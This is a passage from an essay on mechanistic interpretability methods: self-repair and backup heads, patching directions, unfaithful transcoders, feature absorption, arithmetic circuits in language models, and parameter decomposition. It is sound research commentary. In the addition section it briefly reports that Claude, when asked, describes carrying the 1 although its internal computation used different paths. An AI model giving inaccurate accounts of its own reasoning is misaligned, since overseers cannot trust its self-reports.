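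The full circuit passed only these easier versions of the test. A greedy search, which added heads to K one at a time to maximize the gap, found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. The naive circuit had similarly large gaps. The sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't say what they had in common. The completeness tests therefore showed that the full circuit was better than the naive one, but that neither was the whole mechanism.

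### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from *dropout*, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so it learns not to depend on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that DeepMind had trained without dropout. Dropout may still have contributed to the backups in GPT-2, but similar compensation can arise without it.

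McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and removed each layer's attention or MLP output in turn by substituting values from other prompts. A layer's *direct effect* is what its output adds to the answer's logit when everything else stays fixed. Its *total effect* is how much the logit changes when the output is removed and later layers can react. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although removal also deprives later layers of information and so would be expected to do at least as much damage.

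Compensation was strongest for the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that directly contributes 1 logit would therefore appear to contribute only 0.3 in an ablation study. In one example, removing the attention output of layer 18 increased the contribution of layer 20's attention output. The researchers named this the Hydra effect. But part of the compensation came from late MLPs that normally suppress the leading answer and did so less after the removal. At layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the compensation came from these MLPs.

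Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary training text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They defined self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

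Rushing and Nanda's search for the causes of self-repair is important here because two of the mechanisms they found involve no backup. One is LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so everything left counts for more. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, of which a head supplies 0.5, and removing the head makes LayerNorm scale up the rest by 2%. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. They put LayerNorm's share at around 30%, but they give this once as a share of the head's direct effect and once as a share of the self-repair, which are different quantities. I take the figure only as a sign that the share isn't small.

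The other mechanism is called anti-erasure. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction. The logit then falls by only 0.3, even though no other component has taken over the head's function. A few neurons accounted for much of the anti-erasure on any one token, but they differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

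Rushing and Nanda also offer a more speculative explanation for the cases where another head does take over. Each layer may refine a provisional answer from the layers before it, so the first head that can make a given correction makes it, leaving later heads nothing to correct. This fits their observation that the "backup" name movers in GPT-2 small move names on other text even when no heads have been removed. It fits less well with induction heads, which don't seem to have substitutes.

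More recent work suggests that erasure is routine. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers write to the residual stream during ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to write partly in the opposite direction to the layer before it. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and appeared only as training progressed. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When the output was removed, the next layer often wrote some of the missing content itself, though the researchers caution that this may be a separate kind of self-repair. GPT-2 doesn't show this opposition, so the opposition probably doesn't explain the backup name movers.

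A small ablation effect is weak evidence that a part is unimportant, because later parts may compensate for its removal. Such compensation is also only weak evidence of a backup path. To narrow down its cause, a researcher can hold the LayerNorm scale at its original value and then measure which later parts contribute more and which only subtract less.

### Noising and denoising

The direction of patching also affects which paths a researcher finds. In *noising*, we run the network on a clean input, where it shows the behaviour, and replace one part's activation with its value from a corrupted input, where it doesn't. In *denoising*, we run the network on the corrupted input and insert one activation from the clean input.

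If two parts feed an AND, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Restoring only one doesn't bring the behaviour back, so denoising one part at a time finds neither. With an OR, restoring either part is enough, so denoising finds both, but corrupting only one changes nothing, so noising one part at a time finds neither. Chen and colleagues add a third arrangement, the ADDER, in which each part contributes its own share, so both methods find all the parts. Most circuit searches use noising. A search that discards parts as it goes keeps one part of each OR, because the last one left is essential by then. Methods that estimate effects from gradients can miss every part of an OR.

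In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a network adds the output of an AND to the output of an OR, each with two inputs. The smallest circuit that reproduces the network leaves out one input of the OR, and the smallest circuit whose removal disables the network leaves out one input of the AND. Choosing the circuit with the fewest edges therefore omits part of the mechanism in both cases.

They propose running both kinds of search and comparing the results. An edge that only noising finds belongs to an AND, an edge that only denoising finds belongs to an OR, and an edge that both find belongs to an ADDER. This works best when we test every edge separately, because a greedy noising search keeps one edge of an OR, and since denoising also finds that edge, it would look like part of an ADDER. In their experiments on language models, ORs typically joined backup paths for the same function, while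 ANDs often joined different functions that were all necessary.

I doubt that three arrangements are enough, because an OR gate doesn't describe a backup that stays idle. In a network with such a backup, path one computes *a* AND *b* as before, but path two computes it only when path one outputs 0. The final OR is unchanged. The table compares this network with the original. The clean input is *a* = *b* = 1, and on the corrupted input both paths output 0.

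| Intervention | Output with two equal paths | Output with a main path and an idle backup |
|---|---|---|
| Noise path one | 1 | 1 |
| Noise path two | 1 | 1 |
| Noise both paths | 0 | 0 |
| Denoise path one | 1 | 1 |
| Denoise path two | 1 | 0 |

Denoising reveals both equal paths but misses the idle backup, because the backup's clean activation is 0, which leaves nothing to restore. Neither method finds the backup when applied to one part at a time. To find it, we have to remove path one and measure path two's own output, which rises from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers in essentially this way.

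### Preemption and overdetermination

Philosophers studied both columns of this table long before anyone patched a network. In *overdetermination*, two causes both operate and each is sufficient for the effect, as when two lightning strikes hit a barn and either would have burned it down. In *preemption*, one cause produces the effect and prevents a second from doing so, as when a reserve shooter stands down on seeing the first one fire. Under the simplest counterfactual theory, a cause is something without which the effect wouldn't have happened. That theory fails in both cases, and so does single ablation.

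David Lewis answered in 1973 that a cause needs only a chain of dependence leading to its effect. The bullet in flight depends on the first shooter, and the victim's death depends on the bullet, because the reserve has already stood down by then. In the network with an idle backup, we can imitate the middle of this chain by blocking path one's signal to the OR while path two still receives it. Path two stays idle, and the output falls to 0. This method, called path patching, is how Wang and colleagues could identify the name movers even though removing them did little damage. Lewis set symmetrical overdetermination aside, saying he had no firm opinions about such cases.

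Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl replaced the chain with a rule about what to hold fixed. In the modified version in Halpern's *Actual Causality* (2016), a set of variables is a cause of an outcome if changing it would change the outcome while some other variables stay at their actual values, and no smaller part of the set would do. In the preemption network, if we hold path two, the backup, at its actual value of 0 and switch off path one, the output changes, so path one is a cause and path two isn't. In the network with two equal paths, neither path passes the test alone, but the pair does, so each path is part of a cause. An earlier version of the definition counts each path as a cause by itself.

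Aaron Mueller brought these problems to interpretability in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024). He argues that counterfactual methods predictably miss causes when several are independently sufficient. He also argues that dependence in neural networks isn't transitive, so researchers can't simply join local effects into a circuit. For example, in the earlier case of cancelling paths from X to Y, Z depends on X and Y depends on Z, but changing X has no effect on Y. McGrath and colleagues also use this case as a toy model of erasure.

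Intervening on combinations of parts is the obvious remedy, but it soon requires a lot of computation. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples, and finding its backup heads required removing three particular heads together. Knowing which heads do the same job helps far more than extra computing power, because it reduces the number of combinations to test.

### Searching again after removing a circuit

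We can also remove a whole circuit and search for another. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) did this in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* for GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. The task was to predict whether a person or a thing comes next. "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" suggests a thing. They ranked edges using gradients and took the smallest tested circuit that recovered at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence. This circuit contained 1.74% of the edges in Qwen and roughly 7–13% in the other models.

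After removing this circuit, they ran the same search on what remained. Across the four models, the best new circuit recovered at most 0.04% of the difference. When they removed only the 20 highest-ranked edges, the best new circuit recovered 1.6% to 5.6%. Those 20 edges were unusually important. In Qwen, removing them left 1.5% of the effect, while removing any other set of 20 they tried left at least 58%.

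This is good evidence against a compact second circuit that is fully separate from the first. Punzo and colleagues say it doesn't exclude a backup that is spread over many edges, or one that would appear only with other data or another measure of success. I think a more serious possibility is that a backup shares an essential edge with the circuit. The connection from the input to the first MLP was among the most important edges in their circuits. If a backup also depends on that connection for information about which verb is in the sentence, removing the circuit disables the backup too, just as removing the final OR cuts off both paths in the small network.

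The name-moving circuit shows how this could mislead someone. Its backup heads replace the name movers, but they probably still depend on the earlier heads that mark "John" as the name to avoid. Wang and colleagues found the backups because they removed only the name movers. If they had removed the entire naive circuit, the earlier heads would have gone too, and a new search might well have found nothing even though the model has backups.

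### Whether an idle backup is part of the mechanism

One could object that a backup doesn't belong in an account of the mechanism a network uses. On an ordinary input, an idle backup adds nothing to the output and, by Halpern's definition, isn't one of its causes. It starts to contribute only after an ablation, which can put the network into states that no input would produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair may be an uninteresting by-product of such states, as the LayerNorm effect seems to be. On this view, the shorter circuit correctly omits the backup.

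The case for including the backup starts from the causal definition of a mechanism, which covers what happens when someone changes the parts. A circuit without the backup wrongly predicts that removing the name movers will destroy the behaviour. An idle backup can also be causally connected to the main path in the intact network. In the network with a main path and a backup, path one keeps path two at 0 on every clean input. Whether a backup is idle also depends on the chosen inputs, since the backup name movers do move names in other text.

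McGrath and colleagues leave open whether responsibility lies with the layer that has the effect in the intact network or with the parts that compensate for its loss. I think each answer fits a different question. The name movers and the heads that feed them produced "Mary" on this run, so an explanation of that output should leave out the backups. The backups should be included if we want to explain what makes the model able to name the right person, or what someone would have to remove to stop it. A researcher who gives the shorter circuit should therefore claim only to have explained what produced the output on this run.

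A description of the network should still include both paths when they are equal. Both are active whenever the network outputs 1, and the only reason to omit one is to shorten the description.

### An order for the tests

It makes sense to begin with the tests that need the fewest runs, because their results show which combinations are worth trying.

1. Run the circuit alone. If it reproduces the behaviour, it is sufficient on these inputs, and other circuits may be too.
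2. Noise each part separately and compare the fall in the score with the part's direct effect, once with the LayerNorm scale free to change and once with it held fixed. If the two agree, nothing much is compensating. If the fall is smaller only when the scale is free, the cause is rescaling. If it is smaller in both cases, look at the later parts: one that contributes more is a candidate backup, and one that subtracts less points to erasure.
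3. Denoise each part separately. A part that restores the behaviour here but made no difference in the noising test has a substitute somewhere. If the substitute shows the same pattern, the two are probably equal paths. If no other part does, suspect an idle backup.
4. Remove all the parts that do one job, such as the name movers, from both the circuit and the network. If the network does better than the circuit, the circuit lacks a substitute for that job. Measure the direct effects again in the damaged network, add the parts that have grown, and repeat.
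5. Compute the completeness score for random sets of parts and then for sets from a greedy search. Small gaps on the random sets show only that omissions are hard to hit by chance. A large gap from the greedy search shows that something is missing, even if nobody can yet say what.
6. Remove the rest of the circuit but keep any early connection or final step that a second pathway would have to share, and search again. A new circuit that restores the behaviour is a second pathway. If the search finds nothing, there is probably no compact alternative that this method can detect on these inputs, but a backup spread thinly over thousands of edges could still be there.

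## Detecting distributed computation behind a sparse description

Removing one pathway to find a second works only if both are compact. When a computation is spread over thousands of connections, researchers often train a *sparse replacement model*, which imitates parts of the network while using few active units on each input. They then draw the circuit using the replacement's units. The training keeps the description short, but the replacement may reach the right outputs by steps the network doesn't take. Researchers can also mistake a combination of many partial rules for one short algorithm.

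### A transcoder that memorises

A common replacement model is the *transcoder*, which predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. A sparse autoencoder only rewrites activations, so a poor one describes their contents awkwardly. Because a transcoder models a computation, it can match the layer's outputs while computing them differently, as Olah (2025) shows in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*.

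In his example, the network takes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two units per number:

*y*ᵢ = ReLU(*x*ᵢ) + ReLU(−*x*ᵢ).

Each number in the training inputs is either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs, with a penalty on active units, recovers almost exactly the same pairs of units. Olah then made one input, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...), account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra unit that adds

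*p* · ReLU(λ*p*·*x* − *b*)

to the output, where λ and *b* are constants that control when the unit responds. It responds to *p* and outputs *p*. The network has nothing like it, since it treats *p* as three separate numbers that happen to be 1.

Training produces this unit because it reduces the number of active units. The ordinary solution needs three on *p*, one for each 1 in the list. The extra unit can replace all three if they stay off, and in Olah's transcoder they had shifted so that they no longer responded to *p*. This saves two active units on 5% of the inputs, or 0.1 per input on average. The reward for memorising is this saving multiplied by the penalty strength, which fits Olah's finding that the product of repetition and penalty strength controls whether such units form.

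The outputs agree at *p* but can differ close to it. Suppose λ = 1 and *b* = 2. Near *p*, the extra unit's value is then *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2. If we lower *x*₂ from 1 to 0.9, the network's first three outputs are 1, 0.9 and 1. If no other unit becomes active, the transcoder's first three outputs are all 0.9, as though each output depended on all three inputs.

Olah's proposed remedy uses this difference by penalising any mismatch between the transcoder's *Jacobian* and the layer's. The Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorising unit, although some of the other units remained slightly distorted. The penalty can also be lowered by units that have large weights but are barely active, since these change the Jacobian but barely reduce sparsity. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a network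 spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other features, its Jacobian will contain small effects that an explanation should probably leave out. Olah presents this work as a preliminary note.

An ordinary transcoder has some protection against wrong mechanisms because it replaces one layer at a time, so it has to reproduce the network's state after every layer. Similarly, a program that had to match merge sort's memory after every step could hardly be running bubble sort.

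### Skipping a step

A *cross-layer transcoder* provides only part of this protection. Each of its units reads the network's state at one layer but can write to the outputs of that layer and every later one. Researchers introduced this design because successive layers often strengthen the same feature, which an ordinary transcoder lists again at each layer. But a unit that can write to later layers can also skip the steps the network performs in between.

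In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a study from 2026, researchers tested this on a network they had built by hand. It computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), where each input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four units:

*e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1)
*f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1)
*g* = ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1)
*h* = ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1).

If *a* and *b* differ, either *e* or *f* is 1, and if *c* and *d* differ, either *g* or *h* is 1. The second layer computes ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1), which is 1 only when both pairs differ. The mechanism therefore has two steps, and the second uses only the results of the first.

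The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer units was ever active. Four of its first-layer units each responded to one of the four inputs for which the answer is TRUE, and wrote the final answer directly. Four others detected a match in one of the pairs and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values. An ordinary transcoder trained on the same network did learn the second step, computing it from *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*.

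We can see why the penalty favours the shortcut by counting active units in three possible replacements. The first copies the network. The second has a separate first-layer unit for each of the twelve inputs on which at least one pair differs, but still computes AND in the second layer. In the third, the same twelve units also write the final answer.

| Replacement | Both pairs differ (4 inputs) | One pair differs (8 inputs) | Neither differs (4 inputs) | Average |
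|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies both steps | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Lookup table, then AND | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Lookup table for both layers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

An ordinary transcoder can give the description in the second row, which already misdescribes the first step. It can't give the one in the third row, because only a second-layer unit can produce the second layer's output. A cross-layer transcoder can do without that unit, because it lets a unit that is already active write to another layer.

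The number of active units explains which kind of solution the sparsity penalty favors better than it explains the exact result. The researchers set the penalty to allow about two active units per input, and their transcoder used two or three whenever the answer was FALSE. Its solution therefore wasn't the sparsest available, but it did drop the second layer entirely.

Some cross-layer transcoders are also trained with a penalty on the size of what each unit writes, which should discourage shortcuts. But the penalty is usually based on the length of one long vector that joins the unit's writes to every layer. If a unit writes with strength 1 to each of four layers, that length is √4 = 2. Four separate units, each writing with strength 1 to one layer, would have a total penalty of 4.

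The description's outputs are perfect only on the sixteen inputs used in training. Suppose a lookup unit adds up *a* − *b* + *c* − *d*, stays off unless the sum exceeds 3, and otherwise writes a quarter of the sum as the answer. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1) it gives 1, which is correct. On (1, −1, 0.8, −0.8) it gives 0.9, while the network gives 0.6. Blocking the signals from the first layer to the second also reveals the difference, because the network can then no longer answer TRUE, whereas the transcoder's circuit predicts no change.

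Blocking those signals is also a good test in larger models. When a later layer no longer receives an earlier layer's output, the behaviour should survive if the layers merely strengthen one feature, but fail if the later layer transforms an intermediate result.

### Shortcuts in language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a language model, so the researchers looked for signs of the same bias. They trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active units in the first layer as in later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers traced which layers contributed to the model's top prediction. Almost all the contribution came from the first two layers when they used a cross-layer transcoder, but it accumulated roughly evenly with depth when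 they used per-layer transcoders.

The two tools also gave different explanations of one prediction. The MIT software licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma predicts "sell" with near certainty. The per-layer circuit combines units that promote forms of "sell" with units that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. The cross-layer circuit has no counterpart to the verb units and looks like a memorised lookup. When the researchers set the verb units to negative values, the model predicted "selling" instead, and a similar change occurred on a licence they made up. The verb units therefore affect predictions on text the model can't have memorised, which is evidence that the cross-layer circuit omits part of the model's computation.

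The evidence that the per-layer circuit is right is weaker. The researchers acknowledge that the model may be using a lookup table here, and that the per-layer transcoders may have invented the intermediate structure. Steering shows that a direction can influence the output, but the model might not rely on that direction when it recites the licence. The researchers also examined only MLPs, not attention.

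*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) casts doubt on the idea that the active units of cross-layer transcoders always concentrate in early layers. Its method activates a fixed number of units for each token, in any layer. On Qwen3-8B-Base, most of them were in intermediate layers, which were the hardest to reconstruct. The resulting circuits also scored higher on completeness than those from a version with a fixed number of units per layer. An uneven distribution is therefore only a warning sign. A more even one doesn't show that the units follow the network's steps, because a unit in layer 15 can skip layer 16 just as a unit in layer 1 can skip layer 2.

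The 2026 study suggests two changes to the design but does not test them. One is to penalize a unit for each layer it writes to, so that writing to four layers carries a penalty of 4 instead of 2. The other is to let units write only to the next few layers, which would prevent long jumps but still allow a shortcut over one or two steps. Cross-layer transcoders are meant to represent features that really do persist from layer to layer, and either change would make that harder.

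### Feature absorption

Sparsity can also distort a description within a single layer. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, describes *feature absorption*, which happens when one concept implies another. For example, "short" starts with S, so a dictionary with one unit for the word "short" and another for words that start with S has two active units on "short". If the "short" unit also encodes the first letter, the "starts with S" unit can stay off, leaving only one active unit.

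The general unit might then respond to 95% of words that start with S and ignore an arbitrary 5%, because more specific units have absorbed the information for those words. Its label would still be "starts with S", and a researcher who checked a handful of examples would probably find that it fits.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that the sparsity penalty falls steadily as absorption increases, as long as the specific concept sometimes occurs. Here is a simplified version of the argument. Suppose the general concept is present on a fraction *P* of tokens and the specific one on a fraction *Q*, and each has strength 1. Let δ be the share of the general concept that the specific unit has absorbed, from 0 to 1. On tokens with the specific concept, the specific unit has activation 1 and the general unit has 1 − δ. If we ignore any charge for what the units write, the average total activation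 is

*P* + *Q*(1 − δ),

which falls from *P* + *Q* to *P* as δ rises to 1. The reconstruction can stay perfect throughout, since the specific unit writes whatever the general one no longer does.

This kind of error is hard to notice from outputs or reconstructed activations, but it appears when someone intervenes on the units. Switching off the "starts with S" unit should remove the first letter from the network's state, but it has no effect on "short", where that unit is already off. One might conclude that the network doesn't use the first letter of "short", even though it represents that letter in the same direction as for every other S word. Testing the direction itself, or finding every unit that writes to it, is safer than drawing a conclusion from one unit.

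### Many rules for one sum

A short description can also mislead when there is no replacement model. If a language model adds two numbers correctly, we can describe what it computes as *a* + *b*, and the shortest familiar method is the one children learn, which adds column by column and carries. Several groups have studied the internals of language models to find the method they use, and their accounts at first seem incompatible. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides the earlier work into one camp that finds algorithms and another that finds collections of heuristics.

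In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for heuristics. They studied four models, chiefly Llama 3 8B, with prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Using activation patching, they found a circuit that accounted for 96% of the model's performance by their measure. A few attention heads bring the numbers to the final position, and MLPs in the later half of the network produce the answer there, using only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%.

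Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One, for instance, is strongly active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Suppose other neurons do the same for results from 140 to 165 and for results that end in 8. Each rule leaves several candidates, but only 158 satisfies all three. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to one of their rule types, and concluded that the model uses a "bag of heuristics" with no single coherent algorithm. A neuron counted as a match if the overlap between the prompts that activated it and those the rule predicted exceeded 0.6, so the fit could be far from exact.

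Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a coherent algorithm in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). It resembles one that researchers had already found in small networks trained on modular addition, where numbers return to 0 after reaching a limit. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares it to adding hours on a clock. The network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles.

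On a circle with a period of 10, each unit is 36 degrees. To add 36 and 59, we place 36 at 216 degrees and 59 at 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, so the sum lands at 180 degrees. That is the position of 5, the last digit of 95. The network can add the angles with the formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. Neighbouring answers lie close together on one circle, so a network uses several circles with different periods to single out the right answer.

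Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as a helix, which combines circles with a component for overall size. In one model, MLPs in layers 14–18 build the helix for *a* + *b*, and layers 19–27 turn it into an answer. At some layers, a description with nine parameters fitted the state at the final position better than a general-purpose one with 27 dimensions.

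Anthropic's 2025 account of its model Claude describes two parallel paths for adding 36 and 59. One path estimates that the answer is around 92, while the other works out from 6 and 9 that it must end in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes carrying the 1. Anthropic found these paths using a cross-layer transcoder, so this description may also skip an intermediate step.

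### Whether the accounts of addition conflict

The three accounts overlap. A neuron that favours results ending in 8 can be described as a heuristic or as a point on the period-10 circle. A neuron that favours results from 150 to 180 could belong to Claude's estimating path or to the size component of the helix. The accounts also cover different models, number ranges and operations, so all three could be correct about the cases they cover.

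The most detailed evidence so far comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It represents the months on a circle, but it does not answer by turning the circle six places, which is the obvious short explanation and the one that the small modular-addition networks would lead one to expect.

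Interventions showed that the model computes an ordinary sum before converting it to a month. Feucht and colleagues took the part of the state that carries the sum in a question about months and inserted it into an addition prompt. The model tended to output 3 when the sum was 3 and 15 when it was 15, although both mean March. The two sums would have had the same effect if the model had already converted them to a position in the year. Inserting the sum from "6 + 8 =", which is 14, into a question about months made the model answer February. The circle of months didn't reliably appear at the final position until layers 22–25, well after the model had combined its inputs at layer 18.

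They traced the addition at layer 18 to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. These form separate clusters, each computing the sum for one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, an interactive explanation from the company where several of the researchers work, shows how the clusters combine for 6 + 8. On the period-5 circle, 6 and 8 become 1 and 3, which add to 4. On the period-10 circle the sum is also at 4, and on the period-2 circle it is even. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) points out that no single circle is enough. The period-5 circle can't distinguish 14 from 4, 9 or 19, but the period-20 circle can.

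This looks like an intermediate case. Each cluster applies a partial rule, as in the heuristic account, but the rules fit together systematically and the model reuses them for months, weekdays and hours. There is strong evidence that the sum exists in this form at layer 18, but weaker evidence that nothing else contributes to the answer. To steer the model through the circles alone, Feucht and colleagues had to scale them to ten times their natural size, which they take as a sign that these features may not fully override later computation.

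*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* argues that a general circuit of this kind supports trusting the model on unseen additions, as far as the circuit still controls the output. That condition matters because the model can add correctly and then fail at a later step. On questions about months that didn't go more than once round the year, the model was right 82% of the time, and most of its errors came when it had to pass December. When it answered a longer question wrongly, such as which month is twenty months after October, inserting its state into an addition prompt still produced the correct sum 63% of the time.

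Two experiments on one model could settle more of the dispute. The first removes the neurons for particular periods. If the model adds angles, errors should be about equally common for all pairs of numbers and predictable from the remaining periods. If it uses independent rules, accuracy should fall mainly on the prompts that the missing rules covered. However, removing only the period-10 cluster might have little effect, because a number's remainders when divided by 2 and by 5 determine its last digit. The researcher would need to remove overlapping clusters together, as in the tests for backup heads.

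The second experiment tests whether each cluster adds angles or stores the answers for all 100 pairs of last digits. Both methods would give the same output on every whole number, so the experiment moves the first operand gradually round the circle from 6 to 7. If the cluster adds angles, the position of the sum should move gradually from 14 to 15, at the same rate whatever the second operand is. If it uses a stored table, the sum would tend to stay near one answer and then jump to the next. Smooth movement in every cluster would be evidence that the trigonometric account describes how the network computes the sum, and is not just a convenient summary.

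### Splitting the weights instead

A replacement model can go wrong partly because it has more units than the network it imitates and often a different nonlinearity. *Parameter decomposition*, used by Braun and colleagues in 2025, avoids these differences by splitting the network's own weights into a sum of simple components, chosen so that as few as possible are needed on any input.

At each training step, Braun and colleagues use gradients to estimate how much each component matters to the output on a given input. They then add up only the components with the highest estimates, run the network with the resulting weights, and adjust the components to bring its output closer to the original network's. A penalty also pushes each component to involve few directions and few layers. The method recovered the known mechanisms, with small errors, in three toy networks, including one whose mechanisms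 were spread over several layers. But every component was as large as the whole network, which made the method too computationally demanding for realistic models. Gradient estimates of importance can also be wrong.

The 2026 method of Bushnaq and colleagues, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), uses much smaller pieces. Each piece belongs to one weight matrix and is a column vector times a row vector, so it reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. A second network predicts each piece's *causal importance* on each token, from 0 to 1. The researchers may remove a piece wholly or partly if its importance is 0, but must keep it if its importance is 1.

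VPD requires the output to stay about the same whichever combination of unimportant pieces we remove, so its description can't omit pieces just because they cancel each other. Suppose two pieces contribute +5 and −5 to the same score. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant pieces together would let us leave both out. But removing only one changes the score by 5, so VPD has to count both as important.

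This rule would also catch the memorising unit in Olah's example. Suppose a decomposition contains a special piece that produces the right output on *p*, and marks the three ordinary pieces as unimportant there. Because unimportant pieces are optional, a test can leave them on alongside the special piece. The output for *p* could then be (2, 2, 2, 0, ...) instead of (1, 1, 1, 0, ...), so the decomposition fails. VPD excludes a lookup table with one component per training input for the same reason.

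There are too many combinations to try them all, so VPD samples some at random and finds others with an *adversary*, a search that uses gradients to find the partial removals that damage the output most. Training then adjusts the pieces and their importances until the damage is small.

### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices, not counting those that encode and decode tokens, into 38,912 pieces. Only about 10,000 of these pieces had any effect, and on average 205 were important at each position in the text.

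With every piece switched on, the model's prediction loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. Randomly removing unimportant pieces raised it to 2.84, and keeping only the important pieces raised it to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff for importance. The original model had reached a loss of 3.02 after 8% of its training compute, and 2.84 after about 27%. A description that uses only the important pieces therefore leaves out much of what the model learned in the remaining 92%.

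VPD needed fewer active pieces than transcoders for the same loss when each method used its usual training objective. This advantage disappeared when the methods had matching objectives, although VPD depended less on being tested the way it was trained. The evidence on feature splitting is clearer. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD up to eight times as many pieces, it still used only 6,500–7,000. Transcoders used almost all their extra units, often by splitting a general feature into narrower ones. This suggests that the number of pieces VPD finds depends more on the network than on the size of the dictionary.

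The pieces also revealed attention behaviours that a list of heads would leave out. In the model's second attention layer, one of the six heads gives most of its attention to the preceding token, so the shortest account would be that it is the previous-token head. VPD found a pair of pieces that interacts most strongly at short distances in several heads at once. Removing one of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing other pieces of the same kind had no distinguishable effect.

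The heads don't seem to be copies of one another. They mostly read different information from the preceding tokens and write it in different directions, overlapping only slightly, so describing only one head would lose information. In a second behaviour, one of the same two pieces works with a different partner to direct attention to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and different heads cover different distances. In a third behaviour, two overlapping detectors pick out phrases such as "it is" and "there is". The first detector sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, an error that the short label "detects 'it is'" would omit.

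The model's handling of brackets shows how much the strict test can lengthen an explanation. After "< u , v", the model predicts a closing bracket with probability 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues could explain this prediction with 14 pieces if they required only that those pieces work alone, but this circuit failed completely when an adversary could switch the other pieces partly on. For a similar prediction two tokens earlier, the circuit that withstood the adversary had 162 pieces. The small circuit does identify some of the main routes, but presenting it as the mechanism would leave out most of the computation.

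### Faithful, or harder to fool

Bushnaq and colleagues think that components meeting all their requirements would be strong candidates for the network's real mechanisms, but their own decomposition doesn't yet meet them. They ran an adversarial search for combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal would damage the model, then measured how far the damaged model's predictions diverged from the original's, where 0 means no difference. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, and 40.2 after 320. Longer searches therefore find combinations of these pieces whose removal severely disrupts the output.

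Even a correct decomposition may have a divergence above 0. Networks store many features in overlapping directions, so unused pieces always interfere with the computation a little. An adversary can make thousands of these small effects add up and change the output, and a rule that forbade this might exclude every short description. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only to the removals that people are likely to make in practice. That is sensible for someone who wants to edit a model, but it makes faithfulness depend on what the researcher plans to do.

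The importances also don't show how the pieces combine. Bushnaq and colleagues' circuit diagrams show how strongly one piece influences another, but nobody can calculate the model's output from the diagrams without running the model. A few pieces seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on the sign of their input.

One small experiment tested whether the pieces can be used to predict the effect of a change. The researchers found a piece that responds to the first character of an emoticon and rewrote its output to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face. This largely worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. The researchers say they chose the task because it looked easy.

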